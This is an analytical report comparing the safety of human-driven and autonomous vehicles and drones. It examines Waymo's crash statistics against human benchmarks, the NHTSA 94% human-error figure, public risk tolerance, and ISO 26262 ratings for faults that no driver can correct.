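The death rate implied by Europe's single drone death in two years depends on the missing figure for total flight hours. If drones there flew 100,000 hours a year, the rate would be five deaths per million hours, well above the target. At 10 million hours a year, it would be 0.05.

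A rough conversion of the road figures also suggests that drones are not necessarily far safer than cars. At an average speed of 30 mph, the US fatality rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles equals about 0.33 deaths per million hours of driving. A drone fleet that just met EASA's target would kill about three times as many people per hour as cars do. The drone target covers only people on the ground, whereas the road figure includes drivers and passengers. Drones may well do much better than the target, but nobody has the data to show it.

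Limits on flying also keep the number of deaths low. Most commercial drones in the United States must still stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the operator obtains a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, by Pearl and Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The proposed Part 108 would lift much of that restriction. Delivery companies are already expanding, and federal investigators are looking into the crash of an Amazon delivery drone in Michigan, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. If people's exposure to drones grows a hundredfold, a record from the years of restricted flying will be a poor guide to the risk. That record also doesn't separate the effect of autonomy, because EASA groups the 41 occurrences by event, such as loss of control in flight, and not by whether a pilot or software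 was flying.

### The 94% figure

Road data are good enough to examine how far software could reduce the fatality rate. Advocates of driverless cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes, which suggests that removing the human driver would prevent nearly all of them.

*Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015), a short NHTSA report, assigns the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes to drivers. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events that led to a crash. Investigators chose one for each of the 5,470 crashes they studied between 2005 and 2007, visiting the scene soon after the crash when they could. They assigned it to the vehicle in 2% of crashes and to the road or weather in another 2%, and could not determine it in 2%. Of the driver errors, 41% were failures of recognition, such as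 not looking, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions.

Singh warned that a critical reason is not the cause of a crash and does not assign blame. Suppose a driver going at the speed limit enters a sharp bend with a missing warning sign, brakes too late and leaves the road. The critical reason is assigned to the driver because the late braking came last, although a sign, a lower limit or a barrier could each have prevented the injury. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, criticised the Department of Transportation for using the 94% figure. She argued that it takes responsibility away from everyone else who could make roads safer. WHO also treats human mistakes as inevitable and asks governments to design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive them.

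This objection shows that better roads could prevent many of the same crashes. It doesn't by itself rule out that software could too, because removing any one of a crash's causes can prevent it. A driver who had braked in time would have stayed on the road even without the sign. The 94% figure doesn't show whether software would have braked in time, or how often it would make mistakes that a human would not.

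Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, addressed the first of these questions in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey by type. Drivers who failed to perceive a hazard accounted for 24% of the crashes, and drivers who were incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep, accounted for another 10%. Software with good sensors should prevent these almost automatically. Most of the rest involved choices such as speeding, misjudging what other road users would do, or swerving badly, and an autonomous car would prevent those only if its designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

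If deaths followed the same pattern as crashes, preventing 34% of them would save about 12,500 lives a year in the United States, and preventing 94% would save about 34,400. The pattern probably differs somewhat, because the survey left out crashes between midnight and six in the morning, when drunk driving is common. Even so, the difference between the two estimates depends mainly on how the software drives, and neither estimate accounts for the deaths that software errors would cause.

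The survey also covered only actual crashes, so it left out cases such as a driver noticing a child behind a parked van and slowing down. The average of 91 million miles between deaths reflects drivers' many corrections as well as their errors, so software that replaces drivers has to make those corrections as well as avoid the errors.

### Why equal death rates meet unequal tolerance

Suppose software did no better and no worse than human drivers. By the formula, nothing would change, but many people would still object.

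Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to infer from behaviour which risks people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them, as with a power supply. On this view, drivers accept the danger of driving partly because they chose it and control the car. Critics of Starr's method replied that living with a risk doesn't mean finding it acceptable, since people may not know how large it is or may have no alternative. Pedestrians on a busy street, for example, are exposed to the danger of traffic without having agreed to it.

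Later researchers asked people directly, and Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, reported how they ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and motor vehicles second, while a group of risk experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth. So the public didn't regard cars as safe. It feared nuclear power more because the technology was unfamiliar and evoked dread, which goes with a lack of control and the possibility of catastrophe. Slovic also argued that an accident in an unfamiliar system can cause alarm out of proportion to its deaths because people take it as a sign of more to come. That can be reasonable, since a software fault may be present in every car that runs the same software, whereas a drunk driver's crash is little guide to how other people drive.

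Several studies have estimated how much safer people want self-driving vehicles to be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some respondents judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for human-driven vehicles, and others did the same for self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one. On American roads, a rate four to five times lower would mean roughly 7,300 to 9,200 deaths a year, and a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 366. Answers to a questionnaire are only a rough guide to what people will do when offered a cheap robotaxi ride.

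Part of this demand comes from how people see their own driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers in an American online sample rated themselves as safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow one on public roads. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found a similar pattern in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed it to people's belief in their own skill and a general distrust of algorithms, both of which they found hard to change.

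Some of it is reasonable, however, because the average fatality rate includes the worst drivers. Suppose that impaired drivers drive 2% of all miles but account for 30% of deaths. Everyone else then has a rate of about 0.79 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the average of 1.10. A robotaxi that beats the average by 10% has a rate of 0.99, so a sober driver who switches to it faces a rate about 26% higher. If the same robotaxi takes a drunk driver home, it replaces a driver with a rate of about 16.5, and most of the benefit may go to people who never ride in it.

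## Crash records when software replaces the driver

Robotaxis come closest to an experiment that changes the driver but keeps the car. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs its robotaxis on streets shared with human drivers. Its cars include the Jaguar I-Pace, which Jaguar also sold to the public. However, nobody assigned trips to software or humans at random, so the results depend on how closely the conditions in which the human drivers drove match those in which the robotaxis drove.

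### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area with no human driver in the vehicle. The company compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
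|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The counts are approximate and are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided. For serious crashes, Waymo says it avoided 55, which is 95% of 58.

Chance could easily have made the count one or six instead of three. The usual statistical method for rare events puts the long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Earlier releases gave similar results. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer over 220 million. Each release includes all the miles in the one before, so the results aren't independent.

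### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from state records for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles without a human.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate of crashes would make the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

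The next step is to adjust for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide average is 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet drives half its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 4, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that human drivers don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate by nearly half, to 3.77 per million miles. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that of human drivers instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the figures for serious crashes and airbag deployments.

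These choices matter because the benchmark varies much more than Waymo's record. The benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the five areas all lie between 0.52 and 0.86. Even if the low Phoenix benchmark applied everywhere, Waymo's overall rate would still be 66% lower.

The comparison still can't account for crashes being more frequent late at night, because the mileage data don't show the time of day. A Waymo crash also counts as serious only if both the company's report to NHTSA and the police report rate the injury as serious or fatal, while a crash involving human drivers needs only the police rating. But even if this stricter rule had excluded five serious Waymo crashes, Waymo would have had 8 against an expected 58, or 86% fewer.

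The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Police data don't count an untouched human-driven vehicle as a crashed vehicle either, so the rule is consistent. But it misses harm a car causes by blocking the road, which software may do more often than people.

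### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi figure rather than raising the human figure. Companies had reported events as slight as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

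Researchers kept 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged 159 of them reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

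Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts Waymo's injury crash rate there 76% below that of human drivers, while Waymo's own analysis puts it 90% below. Waymo's benchmark for the city is more than five times as high as the IIHS one. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location weighting, since Waymo drives a lot in the dense centre and the IIHS study used the average for the whole urban area. Both methods find a large reduction,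 but its size depends on which streets the human drivers in the comparison were using.

### Which crashes became rarer

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed peer-reviewed analysis. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles through January 2025 and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% below the human benchmark, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, as were single-vehicle crashes. No type was significantly more common than the benchmark.

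Waymo's figures through June 2026 show the same pattern with nearly five times the mileage.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
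| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The reduction is greatest for crashes that depend mainly on the car's own driving, such as running off the road or entering an intersection at the wrong moment. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, which often depend on the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but chance might explain that difference.

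Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, half the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The reviewers found only one case in which a moving Waymo struck another vehicle or a person and might have shared the blame. In that crash, in January 2026, the car hit a child who was in the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before impact, which would have cut its kinetic energy to about an eighth. But it was school drop-off time and the car was just outside a 15 mph zone, so a cautious human might have been driving more slowly before braking.

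The reviewers relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which limits what they could say about blame. They found a couple of crashes in which a car that was hit from behind may have contributed by braking for no good reason.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable result. If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none is

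chance of no deaths = e^(−miles × deaths per mile)

At the US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths on average over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A company would therefore need about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet's death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

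Waymo has about the right number of miles, but people have died in at least three crashes involving its cars. The Waymo was empty each time.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles, including a Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability.
- In Tempe in September 2025, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner and fell into the road, according to the company's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist, and its driver fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
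- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the robotaxi had already slowed from 24 to about 5 mph and that the man hit its left rear side.

Each crash began with a vehicle that a human was driving or riding, and would probably have happened with an ordinary car in the Waymo's place. A fair comparison still has to include these deaths, because the national rate includes every road death regardless of blame. Excluding them would make Waymo appear to have almost passed the test. Two of the three occurred within the 271.3 million miles.

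| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Two deaths, where three would be expected, are very weak evidence about Waymo's fatality rate. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a twelfth of the national rate to 2.4 times as high.

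The national rate is also a poor benchmark. It covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. It also spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle in the crash, whereas this calculation counts the whole death against the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. In Waymo's cities, away from freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, counting each driver separately. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, against the two known. Drivers with the human rate would have two or fewer only about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's rate is lower, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and the human figure includes motorcycles and trucks.

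Serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths, since anything that prevents severe crashes should also prevent deaths, but the two don't always fall at the same rate. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they probably account for two of its three. Among human drivers in these cities, about one serious crash in ten is fatal. The difference may be chance with such small numbers, but it is a reason not to read the 95% reduction as a reduction in deaths.

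Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method can test software without further deaths on real roads, but like the crash survey behind the 94% figure, it can't reveal new crashes that software might cause.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. It estimated that test fleets could take decades or centuries to drive that far. Waymo has reached the lower end of that mileage range about six years after opening its service to the public, but only by carrying passengers before its cars' reliability had been demonstrated.

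### Other operators

Researchers cannot analyse any other American company's record in the same way. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Operator | Driverless miles | Known crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million by June 2026 | About 183 with injuries |
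| Tesla | 380,000 by July 2026 | 8 in the Cybercab's first two months |
| Cruise | No comparable figure | 41 reportable driverless crashes, 2021–2024 |
| Zoox | No comparable figure | 5 with injuries, August 2025 to March 2026 |
| May Mobility | No comparable figure | 2 with injuries, August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Apollo Go (China) | Over 118 million by February 2026 | No public data |

When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat to monitor the car, so those early miles don't show how it performs alone. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim about its later driving, but "notable" has no standard meaning in crash statistics. Even if it covers every injury crash, the distance is too short to prove much. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in Austin,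 380,000 miles would produce about 1.2 injury crashes on average, with a 29% chance of none.

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, entered service later. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes but not the number of miles driven. That count would be alarming over 100,000 miles but excellent over ten million if the crashes were minor. Tesla also redacts most of the useful details from its federal reports, including what happened in each crash, so outsiders can't sort the crashes by severity as the IIHS researchers did for other companies.

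One critical analyst, Motorhead (2026), uses federal reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* to argue that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than the miles driven, and counts five cases in which remote operators intervened. If those operators steered the cars, the cars were not autonomous at that moment, and those crashes are weak evidence of how the software drives alone.

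Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 9 of 41 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. The difference could be due to chance, and without mileage these figures can't show which company's cars crashed more often.

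The Zoox and May Mobility counts include crashes with a safety driver on board. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, may have the largest driverless record after Waymo's, but China's government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors remove posts about autonomous vehicle crashes.

### Objections to Waymo's record

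Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, which benefits from it. Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knew, despite enthusiastic coverage. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report its crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data. The IIHS study checked the crashes independently, but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Inflated mileage is unlikely to explain the study's whole result, because Waymo's cars would have to have driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

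Waymo also chose where to drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, and nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Leaving out freeways and weighting by location deal with part of this problem, but the results still apply only to the places and conditions in the data and can't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

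Another complaint is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. The earlier example, in which impaired drivers cover 2% of miles but account for 30% of deaths, allows a rough estimate. If serious crashes follow the same pattern, unimpaired drivers would have had about 41 over Waymo's distance instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be 93% fewer.

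Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. But empty cars can't explain why crashes of every severity were 68% lower, and they don't reduce the count of airbag deployments, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Repositioning a car without a driver is also a real safety benefit, because there is no driver who could die on the way.

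Empty robotaxi trips may add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that more driving could shrink or reverse the safety gains. Waymo replies that, with crash rates down by more than 80%, total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the improvement. This calculation understates Waymo's case. If robotaxis have 18% of the human injury-crash rate, they would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

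However, many robotaxi miles may not replace human driving at all. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. If a share *s* of a fleet's miles replaces average human driving, and *r* is again the software's crash rate divided by the human rate, then

change in crashes = robotaxi miles × human crash rate × (*r* − *s*)

Injury crashes fall as long as more than 18% of Waymo's miles, including those driven without passengers, replace miles a human would have driven. For serious crashes, the threshold is about 5%. Waymo's service seems likely to exceed both thresholds, since it mostly competes with human ride-hailing. For a fleet only 10% safer than human drivers, the threshold would be 90%.

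Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that road injuries in San Francisco didn't fall between 2023 and 2025, when Waymo was expanding there. The article gives the rise as 2.6%, but its totals of 2,896 and 2,907 make it 0.4%. Deaths went from 26 to 27. These totals show that a safe robotaxi service doesn't quickly make a city's roads safe, but they are a weak test of Waymo's effect, because human drivers in its areas covered more than 4,000 miles for every mile Waymo drove between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's share of miles has grown since then and is larger in central San Francisco, but changes in human driving could still hide its effect.

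Some critics reject the comparison with human drivers. Schneier quotes an author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars who argues that regulators would halt a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a company couldn't defend itself by saying that people would have died anyway. Yet trials of treatments for deadly diseases do continue after deaths, as long as the treated patients do no worse than the others. The analogy is a stronger argument about consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part.

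### What a drone comparison would need

A similar experiment for drones would involve flying the same model over the same routes, sometimes steered by a pilot and sometimes by software, and recording the hours flown and losses of control for each. EASA's accident figures don't separate piloted flights from software-controlled ones.

Such a test would be far more practical than counting deaths. The delivery drone in the earlier example had to lose control less than once in 30,000 hours to meet the European safety target over a suburb. By the same calculation as for cars, about 90,000 hours without a loss of control would show with 95% confidence that the drone meets this limit. Showing directly that it kills fewer than one person per million hours would take three million hours without a death. Wing's deliveries may already amount to about 100,000 hours, so a large operator could collect enough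 data to test its own system.

Waymo's results can't fill the gap, because drone pilots and car drivers make different mistakes.

### An effect that depends on the system

The effect of autonomy on crash frequency varies with the type of crash. For Waymo alone, *r* is about 0.05 for serious crashes, 0.18 for injury crashes and 0.52 for rear-end crashes with injuries, and it is unknown for deaths. The effect may also depend on conditions. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a 2024 study in *Nature Communications* that matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated systems to 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The study mixed driver assistance with autonomous driving, so it can't show which of the two accounts for the worse results.

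Differences between companies are harder to measure because only Waymo has published enough data to calculate a crash rate. Its record shows that removing the human driver doesn't necessarily make crashes more frequent, but not that software always drives better. If another company put worse software into the same Jaguar, the car would crash more often, even with the same weight and top speed and no driver.

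## What is lost when nobody can take over

Crash rates reflect everything human drivers do, good and bad, so they can't be used to isolate what a driver contributes when part of a vehicle fails. Engineers have to estimate that contribution before they build a car, because a fault that drivers can easily handle needs less protection than one they can't. Their usual method comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011.

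### How ISO 26262 rates a malfunction

Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, imagine each malfunction in a range of driving situations, and give every combination three ratings.

- Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly the malfunction could hurt people. S3 covers injuries that may well be fatal.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. This is narrower than the usual sense of miles driven or hours flown.
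- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. C1 means that they can do so easily, and C3 that it is difficult or impossible.

The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how strictly engineers must guard against the malfunction. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut for finding it:

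score = S + E + C

A score of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower score, or a zero on any of the three ratings, requires only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car's lane-keeping software stops working on a motorway bend. A crash could kill someone (S3), and cars are often on such roads (E4).

| Who can correct the fault | Controllability | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
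| A driver who can easily steer back | C1 | 8 | B |
| A driver who can normally steer back | C2 | 9 | C |
| Nobody, or a driver who reacts too late | C3 | 10 | D |

The car, its speed and the fault are the same in every row. Physical form mostly affects severity, while the presence of a capable driver affects controllability, so the standard largely separates the two sources of risk. They still overlap, because a heavy vehicle may be harder to steer away from danger, and controllability also covers bystanders who might get out of the way.

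A D rating means that engineers have to make the fault rarer or limit its effects, because they can't count on a driver to deal with it. It doesn't mean that the finished car is more dangerous. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives a target of no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours at levels B and C, and one in 100 million hours at level D.

Whether the stricter target makes up for the missing driver depends on how many failures the driver would have corrected:

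harmful failures = failures × share that nobody corrects

The standard's guidance reserves C1 for faults that at least 99% of drivers could handle. Americans drive about 110 billion hours a year, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. If every car had a part that just met the level B target, there would be about 11,000 dangerous failures a year. If drivers corrected 99% of them, 110 would cause harm. If the cars had no drivers and the part just met the level D target, there would be 1,100 dangerous failures and nobody to correct them, so ten times as many would cause harm even though the part was ten times as reliable.

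This is a worst case, because a driverless car's software may correct many failures itself. According to Schildbach, finished systems also tend to do far better than the targets. But he thought the targets were generally too lax for people to accept automated vehicles built to meet them.

### Ratings with and without an attentive driver

In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) applied the standard to lane-centering software at each degree of automation. At Level 2, where software steers and controls speed while a human watches, they rated each malfunction twice, once for an attentive driver and once for an inattentive one.

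| Malfunction | Attentive driver, Levels 1 and 2 | Inattentive driver, Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, so the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| Steers too much, so the car leaves its lane | D | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | D | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | D | D, if a human can take over |
| Interferes with other systems in the car | B | D | D |

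Four of the five ratings rise from B to D when the driver stops paying attention, and they stay at D when there is no driver. Under the standard, then, a driver lowers these four ratings only by paying attention. The fifth malfunction, software that steers too hard, is rated D even with an attentive driver, so removing the driver doesn't change its rating.

These ratings are judgments, and the study didn't measure how often drivers rescue a car. The standard was unclear about cars without a steering wheel or pedals, so Brewer and colleagues assumed the worst controllability rating for Levels 4 and 5. They also assumed that no backup system would help. A good backup could do some of what a driver does, which would make the real loss smaller than the table suggests.

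The opposite mistake is to keep ratings that assume a driver after the driver has gone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that this can happen when a company adds self-driving software to an existing car. The car's maker may have accepted a lower integrity level for some part because a competent driver would cope if it failed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automotive software, and his co-authors list rescues that such ratings take for granted:

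- pressing the brake pedal much harder after the power assistance fails
- keeping control after a tyre bursts
- finding a way to stop when debris has wrecked the windscreen
- bringing the car to a halt by starlight after the headlights go out
- trying to limit the damage when the engine or motor accelerates on its own.

Self-driving software has to take over all of these jobs, but its developers may not know what they are if the carmaker keeps its safety analysis private. Even a single system can involve many of them. A companion study, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), derived 73 safety requirements for lane centering. Koopman and colleagues recommend that developers analyse the vehicle's parts themselves and assume that any defect owners have reported in similar cars could happen again.

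A robotaxi may therefore need to differ from an ordinary car in more than its driver. A Jaguar with Waymo's software has the same weight and top speed as one with a human driver, but its brakes and steering may need more backup to be equally safe. Waymo's low crash rates suggest that brake and steering failures haven't caused many crashes so far, but the rates don't show how its cars would handle each kind of failure.

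### Why a driverless car can't just switch off

When driver assistance detects a fault in itself, it can often sound a warning and shut down. Engineers call such a system fail-safe, but it is only safe if someone takes control quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h round a bend with a radius of 500 metres, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If the steering returns to straight ahead, the car starts to leave the lane after about one second.

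Brewer and colleagues cite research in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration warned them, which might be just quick enough to save the car. In other studies, drivers took around 10 seconds to get their attention properly back on the road, by which time the car would have travelled almost 280 metres.

A car with no driver therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps steering and braking after a fault long enough to stop safely. A common design uses three controllers that vote, so two working ones can overrule a faulty third. If each controller has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about one trip in 33 million. A fail-safe design with only two controllers could detect a disagreement but not which controller was wrong, so it would shut down on about one trip in 5,000.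 The shutdown would be a nuisance if an attentive driver could take over, but it could be fatal in a car with no driver.

Duplicating a driverless car's computers isn't enough if a single fault can disable the motor that turns the wheels. In an ordinary car, the driver can still steer by hand when the power steering fails, and Brewer and colleagues rated the sudden loss of assistance only B. A driverless car would need a second way to steer, such as braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. Backup software offers less protection than backup hardware because, as Schildbach notes, even independent teams tend to write programs with the same errors.

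The car must also choose how to stop. If so many systems have failed that it cannot reach the roadside, one option Brewer and colleagues list is to stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but less so than continuing at full speed with failing steering.

### Drones without a pilot

A drone is even less able to switch off safely. If a multi-rotor drone cuts its motors 120 metres up, it reaches the ground in a little over five seconds. It may be able to hover, land or open a parachute instead, but each of these needs some working equipment, and all three may be unsafe over a crowd.

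European rules reflect this difference by keeping autonomous drones, but not automatic ones, out of the low-risk "open" category. Here, regulators give more weight to control than to physical form. A piloted drone of up to 25 kg can fly in the open category, with limits on flying near people, but a 200 g autonomous drone can't, even though it would do far less harm in a crash.

Autonomous drones may still fly in the "specific" and "certified" categories. EASA points out that in the specific category, authorities can match the amount of checking to the risk. Similarly, ISO 26262 calls for stronger protection against a fault if nobody can correct it. To fly over a suburb, the delivery drone in the earlier example has to keep losses of control below one in 30,000 hours. If a pilot could recover from nine out of ten malfunctions, the drone could malfunction once in 3,000 hours and still meet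 that limit. Without a pilot, either the software has to recover from as many or malfunctions have to become ten times rarer.

A drone pilot is a less dependable backup than a driver because the pilot can act only through a radio link. Many piloted drones therefore fly home or land by themselves when the link fails. Doing without a pilot for such a drone takes away less protection than doing without a driver in an ordinary car, at least for faults that also cut the link.

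### The Cybercab inquiry

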